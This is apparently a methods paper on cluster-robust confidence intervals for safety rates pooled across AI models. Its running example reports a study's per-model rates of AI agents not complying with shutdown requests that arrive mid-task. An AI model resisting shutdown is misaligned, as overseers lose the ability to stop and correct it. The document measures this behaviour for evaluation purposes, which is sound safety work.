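# Cluster-Robust Confidence Intervals for Safety Metrics Pooled Across AI Models

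## The pooled safety rate and its standard error

Developers and outside evaluators measure how often AI models misbehave by running them many times on test items that might provoke some unsafe behaviour, such as leaking a password or refusing to shut down. A study of several models often pools all the runs and reports one figure, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. Anyone who wants to act on this estimate also needs a confidence interval, a range of values around the estimate that allows for chance error.

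Standard methods of computing a confidence interval for a pooled safety rate can give widths that differ by a factor of more than ten on the same data. One reason is that repeated runs of one model tend to resemble one another, so they can carry much less information than the same number of unrelated observations. The other reason is that one person may quote the pooled rate as a claim about the models in the study, while another may quote it as a claim about AI models more widely.

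### Notation and the ordinary standard error

A trial is one run of one model on one prompt, and a prompt is any test item (a question, a task, a scenario), usually one that several models receive. A trial scores 1 if the unsafe behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose an evaluator tests $G$ models and runs $n_g$ trials on model $g$, which makes $n = n_1 + \dots + n_G$ trials in all. If $T_g$ is the number of unsafe outcomes for model $g$, that model's own rate is $\hat p_g = T_g/n_g$, and the pooled rate is

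$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{G} T_g = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat p_g .$$

The right-hand form shows that the pooled rate is a trial-weighted average, so a model with twice as many trials counts twice as much. A model-weighted average adds the $G$ rates and divides by $G$. The two averages are equal when every model has the same number of trials, but can otherwise differ substantially.

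The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the study. The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its coverage is the share of those repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, which should be 95%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that actual coverage can be far from 95% when the data are grouped. The standard error is also undefined until we specify what would change from one repetition to the next.

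For scores of 0 and 1 the ordinary formula is the binomial standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for a single model answering independently drawn questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{bin}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

One outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so the total of $n$ outcomes has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which gives $p(1-p)/n$. If the outcomes are not independent, the variance of the sum also includes a covariance for every pair of trials, and there are far more pairs than trials.

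### What changes when trials come in clusters

Trials of the same model share its weights and training. If the first twenty trials of an unfamiliar model are all unsafe, most people would expect the twenty-first to be unsafe too. A cluster is a group of trials that may depend on one another in this way. In a multi-model study, the natural choice is to treat each model, or each deployment of a model, as one cluster.

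The cluster-robust standard error handles this by working with cluster totals instead of single trials. Take each trial's residual, its score minus the pooled rate, and add the residuals up within each model. The total for model $g$ is $T_g - n_g\hat p$, the number of unsafe outcomes above or below what the pooled rate would predict. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clu}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(T_g - n_g\hat p\right)^2} .$$

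Most software also multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$, a correction that matters when $G$ is small. MacKinnon and colleagues include it in the most widely used version of the formula.

Two hypothetical studies illustrate what the formula measures. Each has four models, ten trials per model, and ten unsafe outcomes across the forty trials.

| Study | Unsafe outcomes per model | Pooled rate | Binomial SE | Clustered SE, corrected |
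|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 25% | 6.8 points | 6.5 points |
| B | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 6.8 points | 25.0 points |

The binomial formula depends only on the pooled rate and the number of trials, so it gives the same standard error for A and B. In A, the models differ about as much as they would by chance, and the binomial and clustered standard errors nearly agree. In B, one model always misbehaves and the other three never do, so nine of every ten trials repeat a known result. The clustered standard error of 25 points is exactly what four single observations, one 1 and three 0s, would give.

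The square of a cluster's residual total equals the sum of the squared residuals plus a cross-product for every ordered pair of different trials in the cluster, which is how Miller writes the formula. The squared residuals add up to 7.5 in both studies, which is the binomial part. The gap comes from the cross-products, which add up to 67.5 in study B, where the residuals within a model all have the same sign, and to −2.5 in study A, where they mostly cancel.

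The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures how alike two trials from the same cluster are. When models are draws from a wider population, it equals the between-model variance (the variance of the models' true rates around their average) divided by the total variance $p(1-p)$. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. For clusters of equal size $m$ it is

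$$1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

an expression that economists call the Moulton factor. In study B, $\rho$ is 1 and the design effect is 10. What makes the formula uncomfortable for AI evaluations is the $m$. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but with 3,000 trials per model it gives a design effect of 31, and the binomial standard error is then too small by a factor of about five and a half.

Miller found that clustered standard errors were larger than ordinary ones in real evaluations, though his clusters are groups of related questions put to one model. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where the same mathematics question appears in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

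The method assumes that clusters are independent of each other. *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples* (Hansen and Lee, 2019) proves limit theorems that justify such intervals under this assumption when there are many clusters and none dominates. The theorems allow any form of dependence within a cluster, and the clusters need not share a distribution. Evaluations of several models often violate the independence assumption because they use a crossed design, in which every model receives the same prompts. An unusually provocative prompt can then raise several models' totals at once, which creates dependence across clusters that summing residuals within models does not account for.

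### Fixed and sampled, and the four targets

The standard error depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. Models are fixed if the claim concerns only the ones tested, and sampled if it extends to others like them. The same distinction applies to prompts. A laboratory that compares its seven current products and a regulator that wants to know how frontier models behave could need different standard errors for the same data.

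Official guidance already makes this distinction for prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's statistical advice to AI evaluators, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. NIST notes that on one science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

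Miller's decomposition splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from drawing the question and one from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. If a question's chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Averaging over many runs of each question shrinks the second part towards zero but doesn't change the first. The first part counts as error only if the results are meant to generalize beyond those questions.

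The same reasoning applies to models. More trials on seven models estimate their seven rates more precisely but do not reduce the uncertainty about an eighth model's rate. If the seven models are fixed, the standard error excludes the spread between models, because a high rate for one of them is a fact about that model and not a result of which models the evaluator chose. The two choices together give four targets.

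| Models | Prompts | What the pooled rate estimates | What varies between repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | The rate of these models on these prompts | Only the randomness of each run |
| Fixed | Sampled | The rate of these models on prompts like these | Runs and prompts |
| Sampled | Fixed | The rate of models like these on these prompts | Runs and models |
| Sampled | Sampled | The rate of models like these on prompts like these | Runs, prompts and models |

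The choice can greatly affect the reliability of rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its progress. The paper estimated reliability on a scale where 1 means that a ranking contains no error relevant to the claim. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold. It was between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, with scaffolds treated as draws from a wider set, because variation due to scaffolds then counted as error.

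### A running example: ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether AI agents comply when a shutdown request arrives in the middle of a task. One part of the study used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. Seven models received the same 50 tasks, with six wordings of the shutdown request and ten positions in the task at which it could arrive, for a total of $50 \times 6 \times 10 = 3{,}000$ planned trials per model. Each combination of task, wording and position counts as one prompt, so the 3,000 prompts fall into 50 groups of 60 that share a task.

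The design is crossed, although the same position may be a different moment for different models, because positions are relative (such as "40% of the way through") and each model has its own record of the task. The counts are slightly uneven because a formatting rule excluded some replies. A trial scores 1 if the model did not comply. Replies that neither registered a stop nor met the criteria for non-compliance stay in the denominator and score 0.

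| Model | Trials kept | Non-compliance | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2,852 | 11.68% | 9.54 to 13.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2,909 | 8.49% | 6.34 to 10.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,764 | 3.94% | 3.16 to 4.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,980 | 1.07% | 0.57 to 1.65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,000 | 0.43% | 0.17 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3,000 | 0.33% | 0.03 to 0.83 |
| Fable 5 | 3,000 | 0.00% | 0.00 to 0.00 |

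The pooled rate over all 20,505 trials is 3.63%. The model-weighted average is a little higher, 3.71%, because the three models with the highest rates also lost the most trials.

Biyani and colleagues resampled tasks to compute their intervals because they wanted to describe variation across tasks. They drew 50 tasks with replacement, kept every response from each one, recomputed the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed rates. For Qwen, the binomial formula would have given about 10.5 to 12.9%, so accounting for clustering by task alone nearly doubles the width.

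They publish no interval for the pooled 3.63%, but they do give one for each of the six shutdown requests, pooled over the seven models. These intervals range from 0.78 to 1.48% for the mildest request (a cancelled task) up to 5.19 to 7.61% for the worst (a scheduled shutdown). They give a rough bound for the pooled rate, because the standard error of an average cannot exceed the average of the standard errors that go into it. The six intervals extend on average 0.77 points either side of their estimates, so an interval for the pooled rate that allowed for different tasks would run at most from about 2.9 to 4.4%.

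The other two calculations need only the seven rates. The binomial standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.036 \times 0.964 / 20{,}505} \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 3.4 to 3.9%.

Rounding the rates to 11.7, 8.5, 3.9, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0 and treating the trial counts as equal reduces the model-clustered formula to the spread of the seven rates around their mean of 3.7. The deviations are 8.0, 4.8, 0.2, −2.6, −3.3, −3.4 and −3.7, and their squares sum to 130. The square root of 130, divided by 7, is 1.63 points. The $G/(G-1)$ correction raises that to 1.76, which is close to the 1.74 given by the actual trial counts. With only seven clusters, the multiplier 1.96 is too small, so it is usually replaced by 2.447, from the t distribution with $G-1 = 6$ degrees of freedom. The interval is $3.7 \pm 4.3$, or about −0.6 to 8.0%, which includes impossible negative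 rates.

The clustered standard error is more than thirteen times the binomial one, which corresponds to a design effect of about 180. The 20,505 trials therefore give about as much precision as 113 independent ones. The intraclass correlation is only about 0.06, and nearly all of the inflation comes from having about 3,000 trials in each cluster.

The same trials support three intervals that could be reported with the 3.6%. The narrowest is 0.5 percentage points wide and doesn't account for the choice of tasks or models. The second is at most 1.5 points wide and accounts for the choice of tasks. The widest, at more than 8.5 points, accounts for the choice of models but ignores the fact that all seven faced the same tasks.

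## The case for clustering by model

The intuition for clustering by model is that a claim about AI models in general depends on how much models differ, and a study has only as many examples of that difference as it has models. Some AI evaluators already cluster this way. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, treats models as the clusters whenever the aim is to rank them.

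We need more than intuition to show that the pooled rate plus or minus 1.96 clustered standard errors has 95% coverage. We need a law of large numbers, so that the pooled rate approaches the right value as the study grows; a central limit theorem, so that its error is approximately normal; and a proof that the standard error computed from the data approaches the true one. Hansen and Lee prove all three for clustered data. Econometricians still build on their results. *Two-stage Least Squares with Clustered Data under the Local Average Treatment Effect* (2026) restates their first three theorems as a lemma, and *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) derives more accurate critical values within the same framework.

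### What the theory assumes

Hansen and Lee require independence between clusters but not within them, and they assume that the analyst knows which cluster each observation belongs to.

Clustering by model allows for many kinds of dependence among one model's trials. The trials might all reflect a quirk of the model's fine-tuning. Some might come from a single long session in which an early refusal makes later refusals more likely, and others might repeat a prompt with one word changed. The evaluator does not have to identify or model any of these patterns.

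Hansen and Lee call independence between clusters a substantive restriction. They exclude, for example, panel data with separate effects for each unit and each time period, because removing the period effects creates correlations across clusters. When a claim extends to prompts beyond those tested, prompts shared between models act much like time periods, so a crossed design also falls outside the theory.

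The theorems apply in the limit where the number of trials $n$ and the number of clusters $G$ both go to infinity. Early theory for clustered data assumed that cluster sizes stayed bounded. Hansen and Lee allow cluster sizes to grow too, which suits AI evaluation because running another thousand trials of an existing model costs far less than adding another model.

### When the pooled rate converges

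Their law of large numbers (Theorem 1) needs every cluster to become a negligible part of the sample:

$$\max_g \frac{n_g}{n} \to 0 .$$

The gap between the sample average and its expected value then goes to zero in probability. The theorem also requires uniform integrability, which means roughly that rare, enormous values contribute almost nothing to the averages. Scores of 0 and 1 always satisfy this condition.

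The size condition is equivalent to

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g^2}{n^2} \to 0 .$$

No $n_g$ exceeds the largest one, so $\sum_g n_g^2 \le n \max_g n_g$. Dividing by $n^2$ shows that the sum of squared shares goes to zero if the largest share does. Conversely, the sum includes the square of the largest share, so the largest share goes to zero if the sum does.

With 0/1 scores, the version with squares gives a very short proof of the law. The count $T_g$ of unsafe outcomes lies between 0 and $n_g$, so its variance is at most $n_g^2/4$. (A model that is equally likely to turn out always safe or always unsafe reaches this maximum.) The variances of independent clusters add up, which gives

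$$\operatorname{var}(\hat p) \le \frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\sum_g n_g^2}{n^2} .$$

The bound holds for any dependence between trials of the same model. With seven equal clusters, the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt 7$, or 19 percentage points. This bound is too loose to be useful for a rate near 4%, but it depends on the number of models and not on the number of trials per model.

Hansen and Lee show with a counterexample that the theorem fails without the size condition. Suppose one cluster keeps a fixed share $c$ of the sample however large the sample gets, and all its observations equal a single random value $Z$. Let every other cluster have mean zero and a vanishing share. The sample average then converges to $cZ$, which is still random. (The paper gives the limit as $Z$, dropping the factor $c$, but this doesn't affect the argument.) An AI evaluation would have the same problem if one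 model always supplied half of the trials and behaved the same way in all of them. The pooled rate would depend on that model's behaviour however many trials were run.

Kojevnikov and Song (2021), in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference With Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*, prove that the same condition, $\sum_g n_g^2/n^2 \to 0$, is necessary and sufficient for a consistent estimator of the variance to exist when the dependence inside clusters is unknown and all observations share a mean. Their proof of necessity uses normally distributed observations, but 0/1 scores present the same difficulty. If one model supplies half of the trials and misbehaves in 8% of them, the evaluator has only one draw with that much weight from the distribution of models' rates, and a single draw gives no information about how much those rates vary.

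### How fast it converges

With $n$ independent observations, the standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Hansen and Lee give five examples with $G$ clusters in which it shrinks at that rate, like $1/\sqrt G$, at a rate between the two, or more slowly than both. In the first four, every cluster has $n^\alpha$ observations, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so there are $n^{1-\alpha}$ clusters.

| Example | Dependence within a cluster | Variance of a cluster total | Standard deviation of the average |
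|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $n^{\alpha}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 2 | All observations identical | $n^{2\alpha}$ | $G^{-1/2}$ |
| 3 | Covariance falls as 1/distance | about $n^{\alpha}\log n$ | about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ |
| 4 | Random walk | about $n^{3\alpha}$ | about $n^{\alpha-1/2}$ |
| 5 | All identical; sizes 1 and $n^\alpha$ | 1 and $n^{2\alpha}$ | about $n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$ |

Example 2 covers models that do the same thing on every trial. Example 3 is closer to an agent working through one long session, where each action resembles its neighbours more than distant ones. Its convergence rate lies between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt G$.

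The random walk of Example 4 converges more slowly than both, but it cannot occur with 0/1 scores because a random walk's variance grows without limit. When clusters are equal in size, the bound in the previous section gives a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt G)$, so a pooled rate converges at least as fast as $1/\sqrt G$.

Example 5 can occur with 0/1 scores. Half of the observations are in clusters of one, and the other half are in clusters of $n^\alpha$. With 10,000 trials and $\alpha = 1/2$, there are 5,000 deployments with one trial each and 50 with 100 trials each. Suppose that each deployment gets the same score on all of its trials and that half of all deployments are unsafe. A $1/\sqrt G$ rule with these 5,050 clusters would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but the true figure is 3.6. Counting clusters can mislead badly because the 50 large deployments contribute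 nearly all of the variance but make up only about 1% of $G$.

Fortunately the evaluator doesn't have to know which rate applies. The interval rests on the ratio of the error to the clustered standard error (leaving out the $G/(G-1)$ correction),

$$\frac{\hat p - p}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clu}}} = \frac{\sum_g (T_g - n_g p)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (T_g - n_g \hat p)^2}} ,$$

in which the factor $1/n$ has cancelled. If strong dependence makes the cluster totals swing widely, the numerator and the denominator grow together. Hansen and Lee prove that the ratio approaches a standard normal distribution whatever the rate. *Moment-Based Estimation of Diffusion and Adoption Parameters in Networks* (2023) relies on this property for quantities bounded between −1 and 1, which are mathematically close to 0/1 scores, and also warns that small samples can still distort the tests.

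### When the error is approximately normal

The central limit theorem needs more than the law of large numbers. Write $\lambda_n$ for the variance of $\sqrt n\,\hat p$. Theorem 2 concludes that $\sqrt n(\hat p - \mathrm E\hat p)/\sqrt{\lambda_n}$ converges to a standard normal distribution. Its restriction on cluster sizes, Assumption 2, is that for some finite $r \ge 2$ and some constant $C$,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_g n_g^r\right)^{2/r}}{n} \le C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g \frac{n_g^2}{n} \to 0 .$$

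The theorem also requires the $r$-th powers of the observations to be uniformly integrable, and $\lambda_n$ to stay above some positive number.

A larger exponent $r$ allows larger clusters but requires less extreme data. At $r = 2$, the data need little more than a finite variance, but $\sum_g n_g^2/n$ must stay bounded. This quantity is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen trial belongs to, so if all clusters are the same size, that size must also stay bounded. Data with more moments (finite averages of higher powers) allow a larger $r$, and equal clusters may then grow as fast as $n^{(r-2)/(2(r-1))}$. This limit is the cube root of $n$ at $r = 4$ and approaches the square root of $n$ as $r$ increases.

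Scores of 0 and 1 have finite moments of every order, so an evaluator can choose an arbitrarily large $r$. Even then, Assumption 2 requires the largest cluster to be well below $\sqrt n$. ShutdownMod has 20,505 trials, so $\sqrt n$ is about 143, but the study ran about 3,000 trials on each model.

The lower bound on $\lambda_n$ excludes data in which the observations in each cluster cancel out. The bound would fail if someone filtered the trials so that every model showed exactly its expected number of failures, because the pooled rate would then have no variance. Hansen and Lee see no reasonable setting that violates the bound as long as the data vary, although it comes closer to failing as the behaviour becomes extremely rare.

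The proof of the theorem uses weaker conditions than its statement, and the difference matters a great deal here. Conditions (11) and (12) in the paper are

$$\frac{\left(\sum_g n_g^r\right)^{2/r}}{n\lambda_n} \le C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g \frac{n_g^2}{n\lambda_n} \to 0 .$$

The denominator has changed from $n$ to $n\lambda_n$. Since $\lambda_n$ is $n$ times the variance of the pooled rate, $n\lambda_n$ is $n^2$ times that variance, which is the variance of the total count of unsafe outcomes. When trials within a model closely resemble each other, this variance is much larger than $n$, and the conditions allow much larger clusters. Hansen and Lee use the stricter version in the theorem because $\lambda_n$ is unknown in applications, which makes (11) and (12) hard to interpret.

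### The condition for scores of 0 and 1

For 0/1 scores, the weaker conditions become simpler still. The proof rests on Lindeberg's condition, a classical requirement for sums of independent quantities that need not share a distribution. Let $D_g = T_g - \mathrm E\,T_g$ be the deviation of model $g$'s count from its expected value, and let $V = \sum_g \operatorname{var}(T_g)$ be the variance of the total count. The condition is that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

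$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_g \mathrm E\!\left[D_g^2\,\mathbf 1\{D_g^2 \ge \varepsilon V\}\right] \to 0 .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words, deviations that make up a noticeable fraction of the total must contribute a share of the variance that shrinks to zero.

A count between 0 and $n_g$ cannot deviate from its mean by more than $n_g$, so $D_g^2 \le n_g^2$. Now suppose that

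$$\frac{\max_g n_g^2}{V} \to 0 .$$

For any $\varepsilon$, once the study is large enough, $n_g^2$ is below $\varepsilon V$ for every model. No $D_g^2$ can then reach $\varepsilon V$, so every indicator is zero, and so is the sum. It is therefore enough for the largest $n_g^2$ to vanish relative to the variance of the total count. The exponent $r$ and condition (11) are no longer needed.

The remaining unknown is $V$, and the between-model variance gives a lower bound for it. Let $P_g$ be the true rate of model $g$, and suppose these rates are draws from a population with mean $p$ and variance $\tau^2$. The expected count for a model with rate $P_g$ is $n_g P_g$, which varies from model to model with variance $n_g^2\tau^2$. Randomness within a model can only add to this. So $V \ge \tau^2 \sum_g n_g^2$, and

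$$\frac{\max_g n_g^2}{V} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{\max_g n_g^2}{\sum_g n_g^2} .$$

If $\tau^2$ stays above some positive number as the study grows, the central limit theorem holds whenever the largest share of $\sum_g n_g^2$ from any one model goes to zero. The number of trials per model affects this condition only through how it compares with the other models' numbers.

This is still more demanding than the law of large numbers, because a model's share of $\sum_g n_g^2$ can greatly exceed its share of the trials. If one model has 1,000 trials and 9,000 other deployments have one trial each, that model has a tenth of the trials but 99% of the sum.

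The difference disappears when the clusters have broadly similar sizes. MacKinnon and colleagues find that when each cluster has its own random effect, as models with different underlying rates do, the size condition for normality reduces to $\max_g n_g/n \to 0$, however many moments the data have. They admit it may be surprising that stronger dependence within clusters permits larger clusters, but explain that correlated observations carry less independent information, so a large cluster is effectively a small one. At the extreme, a cluster of identical observations has an effective size of 1.

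### The estimated variance and the common mean

Theorem 2 standardises the pooled rate by its true variance, which an evaluator never knows. Theorem 3 allows an estimate in its place when the mean of the observations is known, and Theorem 4 covers the realistic case of an unknown mean. It shows that the estimated variance, divided by the true one, converges to 1, and that the normal limit survives the substitution. For a pooled rate, the estimator in Theorem 4 amounts to

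$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_g T_g^2 - \hat p^{\,2}\sum_g n_g^2\right) .$$

This equals the sum of squared residual totals in the cluster-robust formula when trial counts are equal. When they are unequal, the difference becomes negligible under the size condition just derived. On the ShutdownMod data, the Theorem 4 version gives a standard error of 1.71 percentage points after the $G/(G-1)$ correction, compared with 1.74 from the residuals.

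Unlike Theorem 2, Theorem 4 requires all observations to have the same expected value. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.68% of its trials and Fable 5 in none, but the requirement can still hold if the models are treated as a random sample. In that case, every slot in the study has the same expected rate $p$ before the draw, and the differences between the models are part of the variance. If the models are fixed, each has its own expected rate $p_g$, and the requirement is not met.

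The consequence of failure is easy to calculate. Write $\bar p$ for the trial-weighted average of the fixed rates. Apart from a small adjustment for estimating $\bar p$, the expected sum of squared residual totals is

$$V + \sum_g n_g^2\,(p_g - \bar p)^2 .$$

The second term is the spread between the models, which is not error when the models are fixed. In that case, the clustered interval is too wide, often by a large margin, and will contain the true value more than 95% of the time.

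Sampling the models does not guarantee a common mean either. If an evaluator runs extra trials on the models that already look dangerous, a trial in a large cluster has a higher expected score than a trial in a small one. Differences in how much unsafe behaviour the prompts provoke are less of a problem. For the pooled rate, it is enough that each model's expected count is $n_g p$, which holds if every model receives the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

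### Two size ratios in ShutdownMod

The running example shows how far apart the strict and weak size conditions can be. The right-hand column below uses the trials the study kept. The last row divides by the total count's variance, as implied by the 1.74-point standard error.

| Quantity | With $G$ equal clusters of $m$ trials | ShutdownMod |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of trials, $\max n_g/n$ | $1/G$ | 0.146 |
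| $\max n_g^2/n$ | $m/G$ | 439 |
| Largest share of $\sum n_g^2$ | $1/G$ | 0.150 |
| $\max n_g^2/V$ | about $1/(\tau^2 G)$ | 71 |

Assumption 2 requires $\max n_g^2/n$ to approach zero, and here it is 439 (or 429 with the planned 21,000 trials). A reader might reject the interval for that reason, but each model accounts for close to one seventh of $\sum n_g^2$, the most even split possible with seven models.

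The ratio of 439 does not establish whether the pooled rate is approximately normal. With ten times as many trials per model, the ratio would be ten times as large, but the pooled rate would vary over repeated draws of seven models almost exactly as it does now, because 3,000 trials already determine each model's rate closely. If the evaluator kept only one trial per model, the ratio would fall to 1/7, which is small enough to suggest a good normal approximation. But the pooled rate would then be a count out of seven, and with a true rate of 3.7% it would have a 77% chance of being zero, so its distribution would be far from normal. The ratio $\max n_g^2/n$ is informative when trials are nearly independent, since the variance of the total count is then proportional to $n$, but trials of the same model are far from independent.

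Economists have met the same problem. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, point out that $\max n_g^2/n \to 0$ is sufficient for normality but not necessary. They calculated the ratio for 31 articles with clustered standard errors in two leading economics journals. In 17 articles the ratio was at least 1, including four where it was between 100 and 1,000 and five where it was above 1,000. They also ran a formal test for a normal limit, which rejected normality for 24 of the 31 articles, including at least seven of the 14 with a ratio below 1. A low ratio therefore doesn't guarantee normality, mainly because cluster sizes can be heavy-tailed.

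Seven models is still a small sample. The last row of the table should also be near zero, but it is 71. This is partly because the bound $D_g^2 \le n_g^2$ is crude for uncommon behaviours, since only a model that misbehaved in nearly every trial could come close to it. But the actual deviations are also concentrated in two models. At the pooled rate, Qwen would have had 103 non-compliant trials, but it had 333. Its residual accounts for 48% of the sum of squared residual totals, and Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro together account for two thirds. Lindeberg's condition requires each model's contribution to become negligible as the number of models grows.

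The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a number on the distance from the limit. For an average of $G$ independent draws from one distribution, it bounds the largest gap between the true cumulative probabilities and the normal ones by

$$\frac{0.4748}{\sqrt G}\cdot\frac{\mathrm E|P_g - p|^3}{\tau^3} .$$

The seven observed rates give about 1.37 for the fraction on the right. With $G = 7$ the bound is 0.25, so the theorem cannot rule out an error of 25 percentage points in a probability that should be 2.5% or 97.5%. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take about 4,200 models. This is a worst-case bound and real errors are usually far smaller, but limit theory still gives no guarantee for the seven-model interval. Even for panels of 11 to 20 models, *GYROval* puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12%, so small panels need corrections that the limit theorems do not supply.

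### Many deployments with their own prompts

The theory fits best when an evaluator samples many deployments separately and each one has its own prompts. Suppose a company has 20,000 customers, each running an AI agent built on the company's models. An auditor draws 400 of these deployments at random, takes 50 logged tasks from each, and scores every task for unsafe behaviour.

The auditor knows the clusters, and no deployment dominates. The random draw also makes the clusters very nearly independent, even though the agents have much in common. Discovering that one deployment leaks passwords does not change which deployment the auditor will draw next. In what MacKinnon and colleagues call the "design-based" approach, uncertainty comes from sampling a fixed population, so the sampling procedure determines the clusters. The theory allows tasks within a deployment to share users, instructions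 and software, and it allows one task to affect the next.

The interval is much narrower with 400 deployments than with seven models. The variance of the pooled rate is the between-deployment variance plus one fiftieth of the within-deployment variance, all divided by 400. If the deployments' rates average 3.6% and have the same standard deviation as those of the seven ShutdownMod models, about 4.6 points, the standard error is 0.27 points and the interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.1%. ShutdownMod's interval runs from −0.6 to 8.0%, even though it has slightly more trials than the auditor's 20,000 tasks. The Berry–Esseen bound also falls from 0.25 to about 0.03 if the distribution of rates has the same shape.

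The interval estimates the average rate of unsafe behaviour across this company's deployments, on the tasks that their own users set, during the period of the logs. It does not apply to another company's deployments, or to the same deployments after a model update. The rate also does not measure how readily the agents misbehave on a standard test. A deployment with a high rate may have a worse agent or more provocative users, and the data cannot separate the two when each deployment has its own prompts.

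How the auditor selects tasks also changes the population. Sampling fifty tasks from each deployment gives every deployment equal weight. If the auditor scored every logged task, busy deployments would count for more, and the pooled rate would estimate the share of all the company's tasks that were unsafe. Busy deployments might well have different rates from quiet ones, which would violate the common-mean assumption in Theorem 4 if the trial counts were fixed. The auditor can avoid this by treating the number of tasks as part of the random draw, as Chiang and colleagues do when they model clusters as independent draws with random sizes. If $p$ is defined as the expected number of unsafe tasks divided by the expected number of tasks, then $T_g - n_g p$ averages zero over draws of deployments.

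Most published evaluations do not sample models at random. Biyani and colleagues, for example, chose seven prominent models, and no list existed from which they could have drawn a random sample. Clustering by model in such a study requires what MacKinnon and colleagues call the "model-based" view, in which the data are one realisation of some underlying process. The population is then the hypothetical set of models that AI developers might have produced under the same conditions. The model-clustered interval is for the average rate of those models on prompts like these, provided that one model's results are independent of another's.

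An evaluator who wants to avoid that hypothetical population can leave variation between models out of the interval. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) does so for 34 language models that answered medical questions. It resamples the questions to compute an interval for each model, then averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to get an interval for the model-averaged rate. The result therefore describes those 34 models on questions of that kind.

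## The case for treating the models as a fixed list

A company choosing which of seven AI models to deploy wants to know how those seven behave. It doesn't need the average rate across all the models that developers might have produced. Differences between the seven are therefore findings, and their pooled rate is uncertain only because the evaluator could have chosen other prompts and a model could have answered the same prompt differently on another run.

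The natural cluster is then a prompt, or a group of related prompts, together with every model's trials on it. The crossed design breaks the independence assumption when models are the clusters, but not when prompts are. If a provocative prompt raises five models' rates at once, all five increases fall inside one cluster, where the theory allows any dependence. The theory still requires independence between clusters, so the evaluator must have drawn the prompts (or groups of prompts) independently.

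The standard error has the same form as the model-clustered one, but sums the residuals within each cluster of prompts instead of within each model. If some models have missing trials, a cluster may contain a disproportionate number of trials from a model with a high rate of bad behavior, and its prompts may seem to provoke bad behavior only for that reason. Subtracting each model's own rate from its scores, instead of the pooled rate, removes this effect.

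Prompts also usually outnumber models. ShutdownMod has seven models but 50 tasks, each with about 2% of the trials, so the limit theorems are much easier to rely on when tasks are the clusters.

### Prompts as draws from a larger population

Miller supposes that the questions in an evaluation come at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. The score then estimates an underlying skill. If a model answers each of $Q$ independent questions $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

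$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the model's expected score on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question $i$. In his example with uniformly distributed difficulty, going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and six answers cut it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who instead treats all $KQ$ answers as independent gets a standard error that shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, although the questions have not changed.

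Questions that enter an evaluation together need one more term. Writing $s_{i,c}$ for the score on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ for the mean of all $Q$ scores, Miller's clustered formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{ordinary}}^2 + \frac{1}{Q^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s) .$$

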